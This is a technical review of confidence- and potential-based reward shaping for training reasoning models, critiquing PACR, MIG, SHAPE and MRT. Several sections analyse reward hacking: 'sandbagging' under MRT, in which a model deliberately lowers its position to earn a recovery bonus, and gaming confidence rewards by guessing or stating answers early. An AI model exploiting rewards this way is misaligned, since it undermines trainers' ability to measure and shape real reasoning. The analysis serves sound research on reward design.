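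The reward therefore adds a second goal, to make the correct answer highly probable at some point in the solution. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no guarantee that the best policy stays the same because of normalisation, the other rewards and an extra term that trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions. Even without these additions, rewarding peak confidence would prevent that guarantee.

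### Does MRT reward deliberate setbacks?

Ai and colleagues say that Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), one of the methods they compare with SHAPE, rewards a similar manoeuvre they call sandbagging, in which the model makes its position worse to earn a larger bonus when it recovers. Whether they are right depends on which formula the program uses and how it uses it.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a model's reasoning into episodes, which words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" separate in their analysis. After an episode, the program can stop the reasoning, make the model answer immediately and estimate how often it succeeds. If Φ_k is this success rate after episode k, the episode's progress is

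Φ_k − Φ_(k−1)

By this definition, a setback has negative progress. If the confidences in the algebra example equal the success rates, dropping the minus sign has a progress of −0.15, and the total progress is 0.80 with or without the setback.

Ai and colleagues attribute a different formula to MRT. In their account, the advantage of segment k is

A_k = R + α(R − Φ_(k−1))

The bonus R − Φ_(k−1) does not include the potential after the segment, so they argue that the model can lower that potential without penalty and then collect a larger bonus on the next segment. That would be true if the program added up the bonuses as rewards. With a correct answer, the four bonuses in the example are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.60, which total 3.25. A solution that goes directly from 0.20 to 0.40 totals 2.30, so dropping to 0.05 in between adds 0.95.

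The same formula has no such effect when it is used as an advantage. The choice of segment k can't change Φ_(k−1), so this term is only a baseline. Suppose the success rate before a segment is 0.40. One possible segment keeps it there, and another lowers it to 0.10. If these are also the chances that the full solution succeeds, R − Φ_(k−1) averages zero for the first segment and −0.30 for the second. The update therefore discourages the second segment, even though the formula doesn't include the potential after it.

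The later bonus doesn't make up for this, because it averages zero with or without the setback. After the setback, success earns 0.90 instead of 0.60, but it happens one time in ten instead of four times in ten. Failure earns −0.10 instead of −0.40.

Ai and colleagues also write that the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum of MRT's advantages over a solution. They cancel under Qu and colleagues' definition of progress, but the sum of R − Φ_(k−1) keeps all of them. If they cancelled, a detour would earn no reward. SHAPE's own formula would also favour some setbacks if its terms were simply summed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping terms total −0.18 for two segments that stay at a potential of 0.90, but −0.10 for a fall to 0.10 and a return to 0.90. SHAPE avoids this problem because, like MRT, it uses its formula as an advantage.

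MRT's actual training procedure leaves little opportunity for sandbagging. It stops a solution after a random number of episodes and samples a group of continuations from that prefix. Half answer immediately and half continue to reason. If 20% of the immediate answers and 60% of the longer continuations are correct, the group mean is 0.40. Before any division by the spread, the longer continuations have an average advantage of +0.20 and the immediate answers −0.20. Every continuation starts from the same prefix, so this comparison gives no credit to the text that made the prefix weak.

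A second variant of MRT trains the model to imitate selected solutions. It keeps each solution up to the point where total progress is highest, provided that an answer given there is correct. Because progress telescopes, the success rate also peaks there. MIG also rewards the peak, but it reinforces the text that follows, which this variant of MRT discards.

Ai and colleagues tracked how often the potential fell from one segment to the next while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SHAPE and with MRT. The rates were similar at first. The rate then declined steadily under SHAPE, but under MRT it fluctuated and sometimes rose sharply late in training. They interpret these spikes as evidence of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately passes through weak positions.

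The curves show that SHAPE led to fewer falls, but its formula should have this effect because it rewards each segment for the potential that follows. A method without that reward will have more falls even if it gives no incentive for them. Measurement error also produces falls. With eight forced answers at each boundary and a true success rate that stays at 0.50, the estimate falls 40% of the time by chance. At a constant 0.99, it falls only 7% of the time, so the rate of falls can change just because the model becomes more reliable.

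Setbacks are also common without a progress bonus. Qu and colleagues examined a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had not been trained with MRT. In solutions with 41 to 45 episodes, the accuracy of forced answers did not rise with each episode and sometimes fell. To show that MRT causes deliberate setbacks, researchers would have to train the same starting model with MRT and with outcome-only GRPO, and find more drops followed by recoveries under MRT.

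## What must the confidence measurement get right?

A confidence probe interrupts a solution and measures the reference-answer confidence p_k, the probability that the model gives the correct answer immediately. This may be very different from V_k, the current policy's probability of success if it continues reasoning from the same prefix. Confidence gains use p_k, but a good baseline for the outcome reward needs V_k.

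Suppose the model can reach two prefixes while working on the same question:

| Text so far | Correct if it answers now, p_k | Correct if it continues, V_k |
|---|---|---|
| The right equation, not yet solved | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A plausible guess without working | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If a program subtracts V_k from the outcome reward, the next step gets an average credit of zero after either prefix. If it subtracts p_k, the average credit is 0.80 after the equation and 0.10 after the guess. This difference does not depend on the quality of the next step, so in a small group it is noise. Crediting each step with its own change in p_k is worse, because training would reinforce the mistake of abandoning the equation for the guess, which raises p_k by 0.35 but lowers V_k by 0.35.

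The two probabilities are equal at the end of the reasoning, when the model can only answer, but they can differ widely at the start. Suppose the model solves the algebra problem 85% of the time, but gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.10 when it has to answer immediately. If both probabilities end at 0.90, p_k rises by 0.80 and V_k by only 0.05, so most of the measured gain is what a typical solution would also have produced.

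### How far apart are the two probabilities?

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) compared forced answers with finished solutions from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on three sets of mathematics problems. They saved each solution before forcing answers from its prefixes, so the forcing could not affect the reasoning. In 679 of 684 solutions, successive forced answers agreed at some point, and half of these first agreements came within the first tenth of the text. The agreed answer was right only 27.5% of the time, while the finished solutions were right 85.2% of the time. Each finished solution is one sample of how the model continues from the point of first agreement, so 85.2% estimates the average V_k at those points.

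These probes recorded the model's own answer, whereas PACR and MIG score the reference answer, but the result still limits p_k. Any answer with a probability above 0.5 is the most probable one, so if the probes took the most probable answer, p_k was at most 0.5 in the 72.5% of cases where that answer was wrong. Even if p_k was 1 in all the other cases, its average was at most 0.64, below 0.85.

Early answers also depended on the wording of the probe. In the first tenth of a solution, two probe phrases produced different answers from the same prefix 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Neither phrase was clearly better, since their overall accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points. Mo and colleagues also hand-labelled 134 wrong answers on which the two phrases agreed. They judged that the model had settled on the answer in only a quarter of these cases and had not converged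 on any answer in more than half. They attributed the rest to the probe's format. An early confidence gain may therefore reflect the choice of phrase as much as the reasoning.

The gap between immediate and reasoned answers depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two on questions about future events. The model's average stated confidence was almost the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. Reasoning may add less on such questions because they depend more on the model's existing knowledge than on calculation.

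More reasoning doesn't always make forced answers more accurate. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the forced answers of two distilled models (14 and 32 billion parameters) became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning on a general-knowledge test. In the first half, they had been about as accurate as a classifier that read the models' internal activations. One explanation the paper offers is that a forced answer relies too heavily on whatever the model is working out at that moment. A model might then answer with a wrong alternative it is checking, even if it would have rejected that alternative a few lines later.

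### Calibration and better estimates of V

A forecast is calibrated if events with a stated probability of 0.6 happen 60% of the time. The value p_k is the probability that the model would write the reference answer if it sampled an answer immediately, so it is calibrated by definition as a forecast of that immediate answer. But it can be far too low as a forecast of the final outcome.

Other methods estimate the chance of success directly. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a language model a partial solution and asks whether that solution is likely to lead to a correct answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier predicted the outcome with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the classifier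 must be detecting mainly how easy the question is for the model, which the group mean already accounts for.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also found well-calibrated information in the activations, but this information is again about whether the model's intermediate answer is correct, not whether its answer will be correct after further reasoning.

Keeping the probe and correcting its scale would take less compute. A program could use finished solutions from earlier batches to learn how often the model succeeds when the probe reports a given confidence at a given point in the text. If this estimate were used as a baseline, errors in it would not bias the update.

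### What Proposition 1 proves

PACR's theoretical argument for rewarding confidence gains is its Proposition 1. Let s be the prefix, h the next step and y the correct answer. Yoon and colleagues imagine an oracle policy, which is the same model choosing its next step with the answer in view. They apply Bayes' rule to the confidence after the step:

π(y | s, h) = π(h | s, y) × π(y | s) / π(h | s)

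Dividing by π(y | s) and taking logarithms gives the confidence gain:

C = log [π(y | s, h) / π(y | s)] = log [π(h | s, y) / π(h | s)]

A step has a positive gain exactly when giving the model the answer would make it more likely to write that step. If steps are sampled from the oracle, the average of C is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the oracle's distribution from the model's ordinary one, which is never negative.

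For example, suppose the current confidence is 0.40 and the model chooses between two next steps with equal probability.

| Next step | Ordinary probability | Confidence afterwards | Gain | Oracle probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.560 | 0.875 |
| Harmful | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.386 | 0.125 |

Bayes' rule gives the useful step an oracle probability of 0.5 × 0.70/0.40 = 0.875. The average gain is 0.875 × 0.560 − 0.125 × 1.386 = +0.316 for the oracle and (0.560 − 1.386)/2 = −0.413 for the ordinary model.

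Under the same assumptions, the ordinary model's average gain always equals minus the divergence in the other direction, so it is never positive. The proposition therefore can't explain why confidence should rise during training.

The proposition also doesn't show that a step with a large gain is sound. Yoon and colleagues assume that a capable model writes faithful reasoning when given the answer. But it might also write a rationalisation or simply state the answer. Both are more probable when the model is given the answer, so both have positive gains.

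### Why rising confidence conflicts with Bayes' rule

In the example, the ordinary model's average confidence stays at 0.40 after the next step. The average stays the same for any set of probabilities that obeys Bayes' rule:

π(y | s) = Σ π(h | s) × π(y | s, h)

The sum runs over all possible next steps. A forecaster that expects its confidence to be higher after the next step should already have raised it.

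Testing this requires all of the model's solutions, including the wrong ones, because confidence rises on average among correct solutions even for a perfectly coherent forecaster. In the example, half the solutions take the useful step and 70% of those succeed, while 10% succeed after the harmful step. The useful step therefore appears in 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of correct solutions, which is also its oracle probability. So Yoon and colleagues' finding that confidence mostly rises in correct solutions does not show that ordinary steps raise it.

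The measurements by Mo and colleagues include both correct and wrong solutions. If the probabilities had been coherent, the average p_k at the early agreements would have equalled the later success rate of about 85%. If the probes took the most probable answer, that average was at most 64%, so the early probes were not coherent forecasts of the later ones. This evidence is indirect because it comes from forced answers by models that had not been trained with PACR.

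The conflict doesn't make the model irrational. A step of written reasoning gives the model more computation but usually no outside information, since the question already determines the answer. The probe after step 2 measures the model's confidence after two steps of reasoning, and nothing in its training makes this equal its average confidence after three.

The lack of coherence also changes Proposition 1. Let Z be the average confidence after an ordinary next step, divided by the current confidence. With coherent probabilities, Z = 1. Otherwise, the oracle probabilities in the table would not add up to 1. After rescaling them so that they do, the oracle's average gain is

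KL divergence + log Z

If Z is below 1, this can be negative. Suppose the model is halfway through a substitution, its confidence is 0.40, and every sensible next step temporarily lowers it to 0.10 or 0.20. Then no method of choosing among those steps has a positive average gain, even if it uses the answer.

If Z is well above 1, ordinary steps have positive gains on average just because the model has done more reasoning. With γ = 1, this upward drift does not bias PACR's unscaled return-to-go, where the earlier confidence is only a baseline. But it does raise the reward for extra steps in methods that discard drops in confidence.

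### A potential that changes during training

In PACR and MIG, the model that supplies the confidence is also the model in training. Within one batch, a fixed snapshot of the model scores every prefix, so the gains telescope. After an update, the same text can have a different score, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two solutions to a question end with these confidences:

| Snapshot | Solution A | Solution B | Higher total gain |
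|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| After the updates | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |

The starting confidence may also change, but it is the same for both solutions. The final confidence, which acts as a second outcome reward, now ranks them in the opposite order. Part of the reward depends on the model's current parameters, so training has no fixed second goal.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the shaping theorem to changing potentials in 2012. In their version, as Bahrpeyma presents it, the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ at time t is

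γΦ_(t+1)(s′) − Φ_t(s)

Here Φ_t is the potential in use when the learner leaves s, and Φ_(t+1) is the one in use when it arrives at s′. The next step subtracts Φ_(t+1)(s′), the same value the previous step added, so the intermediate terms still cancel. The best policy stays the same if the potential at the end of an episode is fixed in advance, usually at zero.

The 2012 theorem doesn't solve the problem with PACR and MIG because, like the original theorem, it requires a fixed final potential, which they lack. Their potentials change between batches, not partway through a solution, so the original theorem already covers the cancelling within each solution.

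Bahrpeyma also warns against claiming invariance for the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own policy or parameters, because the theorem then applies to a larger process whose state includes the learner. A narrower claim holds if a program scores each batch with one snapshot of the learner and sets the final potential to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to the same constant for every solution to a given question, so the expected policy gradient is that of the outcome reward. This holds for every update, even if the potential changes between updates, but it doesn't determine how noisy the updates are.

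A program that reuses old solutions has to rescore every prefix with the current model. Otherwise, the difference between an old score and a new one would include the effect of updates to the model.

MIG detaches its confidence scores from the gradient, so the update treats them as fixed numbers. Otherwise, training would also adjust the parameters directly to make the reference answer more probable after each prefix. Wang and colleagues detach the scores to avoid this second, hidden form of supervised training. The scores still change indirectly, because the outcome reward and the imitation of correct solutions alter the parameters that produce them.

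A frozen scorer, as in *CIGPO*, keeps the potential fixed. But its confidence reflects what the old model could answer, so it may become a poor guide as the policy learns new ways to reason.

### Answers that appear early

A model can raise its confidence in an answer by writing it down, because the probe then only has to copy it. Suppose the model starts with a confidence of 0.10 in the correct answer and guesses in its first step. One time in ten the guess is right and the confidence jumps to 0.99. Otherwise it falls to 0.001. The average rewards for this step are

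| Reward | Average for the guess |
|---|---|
| Change in plain probability | 0.00 |
| Signed change in log confidence | −3.92 |
| MIG's gain over the record | +0.23 |

With plain probability, guessing neither helps nor hurts on average. The signed log gain penalises guessing heavily because most guesses are wrong. MIG ignores the losses, so the model risks nothing by guessing. It could name several candidate answers before starting to work, since each is another chance to set a record. Once a lucky guess puts the record near its maximum, the derivation that follows earns almost no reward.

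Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit if it raises the likelihood of the reference answer. Their separate reward for correct final answers limits the harm but doesn't identify the invalid step. If the gains are signed and undiscounted, stating the answer early changes only which steps get them.

### Answers in a different form

If the reference answer is "1.6", converting 8/5 to a decimal can look like progress. Suppose the conversion lowers the probability of "8/5" from 0.80 to 0.05 and raises that of "1.6" from 0.15 to 0.90. The chance of a correct answer is 0.95 both before and after. The gain is

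- 1.792 if the program scores only "1.6"
- 0.118 if it takes the higher of the two probabilities
- 0 if it adds them

If the reference were "8/5", the same conversion would have a gain of −2.773.

MIG's variant compares scores per token, so it can select a less probable string. For example, a one-token form with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.693, while a three-token form with a probability of 0.3 scores higher, at −0.401. Sampling forced answers and checking them, as SHAPE does, avoids both problems but gives a coarser measurement.

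### Certainty in the model's own answer

Some methods reward certainty without using a reference answer. The average gain can be positive even for a coherent forecaster, as with the fall in uncertainty in InfoReasoner's theory. However, the model may become certain of a wrong answer.

Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and ends with an average certainty of 0.80, while another is right 60% of the time but always ends completely certain. With a weight of λ on certainty, their returns are 0.80 + 0.80λ and 0.60 + λ. The less accurate policy has the higher return when λ exceeds 1 or when certainty is the only reward.

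Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, found a case where extra certainty did harm. To answer a question about an image, their method inserts four adjustable vectors before the answer and tunes them for that question, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The reward is the average fall in entropy from one vector to the next, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Any rise counts as zero.

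The reward raised accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, by 1.30 points over the vectors' initial tuning, so it corrected more answers than it made wrong. Zhang and colleagues inspected by hand the answers that became wrong. Most were calculations whose exact result was not among the options. Before the reward, the model hedged and chose the closest option, which was often correct. Afterwards, it committed to a specific wrong one. This shows how a reward for certainty can make a model abandon a cautious correct answer for a confident wrong one, though the paper gives no count of these cases and the experiment did not train a model to write reasoning.

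Discarding the rises in entropy, like clipping confidence gains, can reward fluctuation more than a steady fall. If the entropies of the four vectors are 2, 1, 2 and 1, the reward is 2/3, while a steady fall from 2 to 1 gives only 1/3.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, introduce the Entropy Trend Reward, which trains models to reason more briefly. It measures the entropy H_t of the next token after each step. The simple sum of the falls in entropy telescopes to H_1 − H_T, which Xiong and colleagues consider a defect because a smooth decline and a series of spikes earn the same reward. They therefore carry part of each fall forward:

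S_t = 0.9 × S_(t−1) + (H_(t−1) − H_t), starting from S_1 = 0

The reward is the sum of the S_t. In a five-step solution, the four changes in entropy have weights of 3.44, 2.71, 1.90 and 1, so an early fall in entropy adds more to the reward than an equal fall later.

The weights also grow with the number of steps that follow. A fall in entropy of 1 at the start earns 3.44 if entropy then stays constant until step 5, and 8.65 if it stays constant until step 20. Xiong and colleagues argue that the reward discourages further steps once the model is confident, but under this formula, steps that leave entropy unchanged after an early fall still increase the reward. They still report that solutions became 67% shorter for one 7-billion-parameter model. This may come from the penalty for rises in entropy, which also carries forward into later steps.

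Their method checks the answer before rewarding confidence. A wrong solution gets −1 and a correct one gets 1 plus the weighted entropy reward, so certainty adds no reward when the answer is wrong. Across many solutions, though, certainty can still outweigh accuracy. For example, a policy that is right 80% of the time and gets a weighted entropy reward of 0.5 for each correct solution averages 1.00, while one that is right 90% of the time with no entropy reward averages 0.80.

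Next-token entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, not about the answer. After "18 × 4 =", a model may give one token nearly all the probability even if the problem calls for a different calculation. At the start of a new step, it may split the probability between "So" and "Therefore" while being certain of the answer.

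## Do experiments show a benefit beyond outcome rewards?

Confidence gains could improve on an outcome reward by providing a graded final reward, making updates less noisy or giving each step more specific credit. Separating these benefits requires a series of experiments. Comparing R with R + λℓ_T would show how much the graded final reward helps. Any further improvement from giving the same reward step by step, as a return-to-go, would come from less noise. Replacing the return-to-go with each step's own gain would then show how much more specific credit helps.

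None of the studies that introduced PACR, SHAPE and MIG ran the whole series. They mostly compare a complete method with outcome-only training, which can show that the method works but not which of its parts are responsible for the improvement.

### Gains and success go together before any training

Yoon and colleagues found links between confidence gains and good reasoning in existing models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. For example, correct and coherent solutions had a larger share of positive gains.

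Part of this evidence is that GPT-5, given a pair of steps, tended to pick the one with the higher gain as more critical. But GPT-5 was asked which step did more to increase the likelihood of reaching the given answer, which is close to the definition of a confidence gain. A step that only states the answer would do well on both measures. The agreement shows that gains match a judge's assessment of progress towards the answer, but it is weak evidence that high-gain steps are sound.

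Search agents show a similar pattern. In *CIGPO*, total gains averaged 4.06 when the final answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports much larger cumulative gains in successful searches than in failed ones during IGPO training.

These correlations are not evidence that training on the gains helps. The cumulative gain is the final confidence minus the starting confidence, and a model that gives the correct answer a high probability usually writes that answer. In CIGPO a frozen model measures the confidence, but documents that let the frozen model answer a question tend to let the model being trained answer it too. Gains would therefore correlate with success even if rewarding them had no effect.

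Ai and colleagues examined how the change in potential over a segment related to the final outcome, using about 410,000 segments from SHAPE's training. A rise of 0.1 went with a success rate about 6.5 percentage points higher when the potential before the segment was at most 0.25, and 5.5 points higher when it was at least 0.5. They conclude that rescuing a weak solution is worth more than refining a strong one. However, they excluded segments where the potential fell from 0.25 to zero from the first group and made no similar exclusion in the second, which probably increased the first figure.

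Zhang and colleagues use the correlation differently. Their method measures confidence after each search and is more likely to continue the more promising partial searches. Completed searches earn an ordinary reward for a correct answer, while those abandoned partway earn a reward based on their cumulative gain. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the method averaged 2.9 points above the strongest baseline with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points above with a 7-billion-parameter model. These results mainly support using gains to choose which searches to continue, rather than as a reward.

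### Complete methods against outcome-only training

Yoon and colleagues tested PACR by training three models on MATH problems, sampling eight solutions per question. They evaluated the models with greedy decoding on AIME 2024, MATH500 (a 500-problem test drawn from MATH) and three other mathematics tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show Dense-PACR's lead over Dr. GRPO in percentage points.

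| Model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR | Lead on all five tests | Lead without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | +3.0 | +2.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. Dense-PACR solved three, four and two more of these problems than Dr. GRPO on the three models, which accounts for about 80%, 90% and 44% of its lead in the average. With Qwen3-4B, nearly all the rest of the lead comes from OlympiadBench, where Dense-PACR scored 8.2 points higher than Dr. GRPO and Sparse-PACR scored 7.6 points higher. Gains from two methods are more convincing than a gain from one, but both are relative to the same Dr. GRPO result, so a poor baseline run could also explain both gains.

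The number of runs behind the AIME scores is also unclear. Yoon and colleagues report averages over three runs, which would correspond to a whole number of problems only about a third of the time, yet all nine AIME scores for the trained models do. But one MATH500 score, 81.9%, can't come from a single run, because each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 points.

PACR also had an advantage in tuning. Yoon and colleagues tried five weights for the outcome reward and four for the confidence reward, and they don't say which data they used to choose the final weights. If they used the test benchmarks, the reported lead would be too high.

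The PACR paper presents Dense-PACR's higher averages as evidence that finer feedback helps. But the two methods differ in more than the fineness of their feedback, because Dense-PACR rewards the size of gains and Sparse-PACR rewards the share of gains that are positive. Sparse-PACR also averages slightly higher on Qwen3-4B when AIME 2024 is excluded.

SHAPE's results are more even. Ai and colleagues compared it with GRPO and MRT on three models and five mathematics tests, sampling about 1,000 answers per test. The table gives average accuracy, with average tokens per solution in brackets.

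| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% (6,111) | 51.9% (4,632) | 54.7% (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% (5,416) | 57.1% (4,238) | 59.4% (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% (9,650) | 74.2% (8,295) | 77.5% (7,404) |

SHAPE was more accurate than GRPO in all fifteen combinations of model and mathematics test, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, so its lead does not depend on one small test. Outside mathematics, it led GRPO by 1.1 to 1.8 points on GPQA Diamond, or only two to four of its 198 graduate-level science questions, and by 2.3 to 3.2 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Ai and colleagues do not state how many training runs they did for each method.

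Some of SHAPE's lead may come from producing fewer solutions that run on without reaching an answer. GRPO's solutions to hard problems often ran up to the 32,768-token limit, which Ai and colleagues attribute to repetitive loops. These loops were much rarer under SHAPE. A solution that never reaches an answer counts as wrong, so a simpler method that stopped the loops might achieve part of the same gain. Ai and colleagues did not test GRPO with a plain length penalty.

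Wang and colleagues tested MIG in two ways. In the first, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of eight tasks and tested it on held-out questions from the same task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | GRPO | Full MIG method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 81.0 | 83.2 | +2.2 |
| MATH | 58.0 | 60.5 | +2.5 |
| Tal-SCQ5K, Chinese | 53.0 | 64.0 | +11.0 |
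| Tal-SCQ5K, English | 62.0 | 73.0 | +11.0 |
| Super-CLEVR (generated images) | 89.0 | 97.0 | +8.0 |
| CLEVR-CoGenT (generated images) | 82.0 | 91.0 | +9.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 81.0 | 87.0 | +6.0 |
| CMM-Math (mathematics with images) | 30.0 | 36.0 | +6.0 |

Each result comes from a single training run. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, MIG would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The size of each gain is much less certain. On six tasks every score is a whole-number percentage, which may mean the tests had only about 100 questions each. In that case, an 11-point difference would be about 1.6 standard errors.

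Besides rewarding confidence, the full method includes self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, and the blank-image gate for questions about images. The eight comparisons test this combination against GRPO, so they can't show whether confidence gains produce any of the three possible benefits.

### Does crediting individual steps help?

A second set of experiments comes closer to an answer. Wang and colleagues trained the models on broad collections of questions, tested them on four other text benchmarks and four other image benchmarks, and removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the 3-billion-parameter models, again from single runs.

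| Training signal | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Correct answers and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| Final confidence ("CoT-likelihood") | 60.5 | 49.8 |
| MIG's confidence reward and format ("MIG only") | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| Full method without self-distillation | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| The same, with the confidence reward divided among steps ("Redist-Prox") | 64.4 | not reported |
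| Full method without the image gate | not applicable | 56.1 |
| Full method | 65.1 | 59.0 |

CoT-likelihood rewards only the log confidence after the complete solution. It scored 2.5 points lower than the MIG-only variant on text and 2.3 points lower on images. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to MIG's ability to identify useful progress within the solution.

However, "MIG only" does not credit individual steps, because it gives every reasoning token in a solution the same advantage. The comparison is therefore between rewarding peak confidence and rewarding final confidence. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic test, confidence usually seemed to end at or near its peak. If it also did in these training runs, the two rewards would have ranked most solutions in the same order.

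The gap may therefore have another cause. The MIG-only setup also rewards the required format and gives no confidence reward to a solution without valid step markers. Wang and colleagues do not say whether CoT-likelihood does the same. Chance variation between single runs could also explain some of the gap.

CoT-likelihood also does not test adding a graded endpoint to the outcome reward. Rewarding final confidence scored lower than rewarding correct answers and format on both text and images, so confidence was a poor substitute for correctness in these runs. The useful test would combine the two and compare the result with rewarding correctness alone.

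Redist-Prox is the only condition that isolates the effect of step credit. It keeps the total confidence reward and weights of the full method without self-distillation, but divides the reward among the steps according to what Wang and colleagues call likelihood proximity. It averaged 64.4%, compared with 64.9% when every reasoning token had the same credit, and scored lower on three of the four text benchmarks and higher on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues say the gap is too small to be statistically resolved with single runs. The result gives no sign that step credit helps, though another way of dividing the reward might work better.

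The effect of adding MIG's confidence reward to the outcome reward is clearest without self-distillation. On text, accuracy rises from 63.9% to 64.9%, with gains on GSM8K and MATH-500 and slight drops on the other two benchmarks. On images, accuracy falls from 54.2% to 53.0%, even though this version includes the image gate.

Adding self-distillation raises the average by 6.0 points on images but only 0.2 on text. Self-distillation selects solutions by checking their answers and format, without measuring confidence, so outcome-only training could use it too. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination. Confidence gains may therefore contribute little to the full method's 4.8-point lead on images.

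The full MIG method also beat outcome-only training at 7 billion parameters, by 2.7 points on text and 1.8 on images, but Wang and colleagues report no ablations at that size. They compared MIG with using a process reward model to pick the best of sixteen candidate answers. That approach scored 4.0 points higher than MIG on text and 12.9 points lower on images. It requires sixteen times as many answers at test time, while MIG's extra computation takes place during training.

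SHAPE includes two partial tests of step credit. In the first, Ai and colleagues varied the number of segments. With one segment, the method measures the potential only at the start and end of a solution, so the reward is close to a graded reward for the endpoint. Accuracy rose substantially between one segment and eight, then levelled off at 16 and 24. This is the most direct sign in these studies that intermediate measurements help. But the number of segments also affects the length penalty. If the reference length stays the same, a solution treated as one segment will usually get the maximum penalty, while shorter segments may get less.

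The comparison between MRT and GRPO may be relevant to the second benefit, less noisy updates. If Ai and colleagues trained MRT with the formula they attribute to it, the potential before each segment acts only as a baseline. MRT's accuracy was 0.2 points below GRPO's on two models and 1.5 points above it on the third, so it didn't consistently improve accuracy. MRT's solutions were also 14% to 24% shorter. Since a baseline doesn't change what the average update favours, this difference in length suggests that the training procedures probably differed in other ways.

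SHAPE was then 2.3 to 3.3 points more accurate than MRT. Unlike that formula, SHAPE credits each segment with the potential that follows, which may explain its lead. It also penalises length, cuts the text where the model is uncertain and gives extra weight to uncertain tokens. Removing the uncertainty-based cuts lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by only 0.3 points, so they are unlikely to explain much of the lead. A test of step credit would require removing only the potential after the segment, and none of the experiments does this.

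### Groups in which every answer has the same outcome

A graded endpoint should help most in tied groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong. The experiments on PDCR, the version of PACR for questions about images, include a comparison that helps check this. Yoon and colleagues added one feature of the DAPO method to GRPO, which is to resample until each group contains both correct and wrong answers. This removes tied groups without using confidence. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

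| Model | GRPO | GRPO with resampling | PACR | PDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 59.1 |

PACR beats GRPO by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 points on the three models. Resampling alone achieves more than half of that gain on the first two models and about half on the third, which leaves PACR 0.1 to 0.3 points ahead of resampling. Most of PACR's benefit on these tasks could therefore come from giving tied groups a training signal, and little from step credit. This inference is indirect, because resampling replaces tied groups with new ones, while PACR keeps them and ranks their answers by confidence.

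PDCR scores 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than resampling, so Yoon and colleagues argue that its benefit is not limited to tied groups. Splitting the steps at random, as described earlier, removed most of this advantage, so the way PDCR groups visual and textual steps seems to matter more than confidence gains in general.

PACR's leads in these experiments are much smaller than the 2.5 to 3.0 points it had on mathematics. This is not a failed replication, because the tasks, the weights and possibly the scaling formula differ. The experiments are also not an independent test of PACR, because seven of the PDCR paper's nine authors also worked on PACR.

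If the main benefit came from ranking wrong answers, accuracy should improve most on the hardest questions. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on MATH by difficulty level for a version of MIG that accepts equivalent forms of the answer. It scored 86.0% on the easiest level, compared with 74.4% for GRPO, but both methods scored 33.6% on the hardest. The percentages fit a test of 500 problems with 43 at the easiest level, so the 11.6-point gap there amounts to five problems. Across all levels, this version of MIG solved 17 more problems than GRPO. The results don't show a benefit on hard questions, though the numbers are too small to rule one out.

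*CIGPO* reports the most extreme case of tied groups. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer HotpotQA questions, which require evidence from more than one document. It scored answers by F1, a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the reference answer, and gave badly formatted answers a reward of −2 during training. Each group had only two answers.

| Training step | F1 with GRPO | F1 with CIGPO | Badly formatted with GRPO | Badly formatted with CIGPO |
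|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 0.429 | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.432 | 90.5% | 4.4% |
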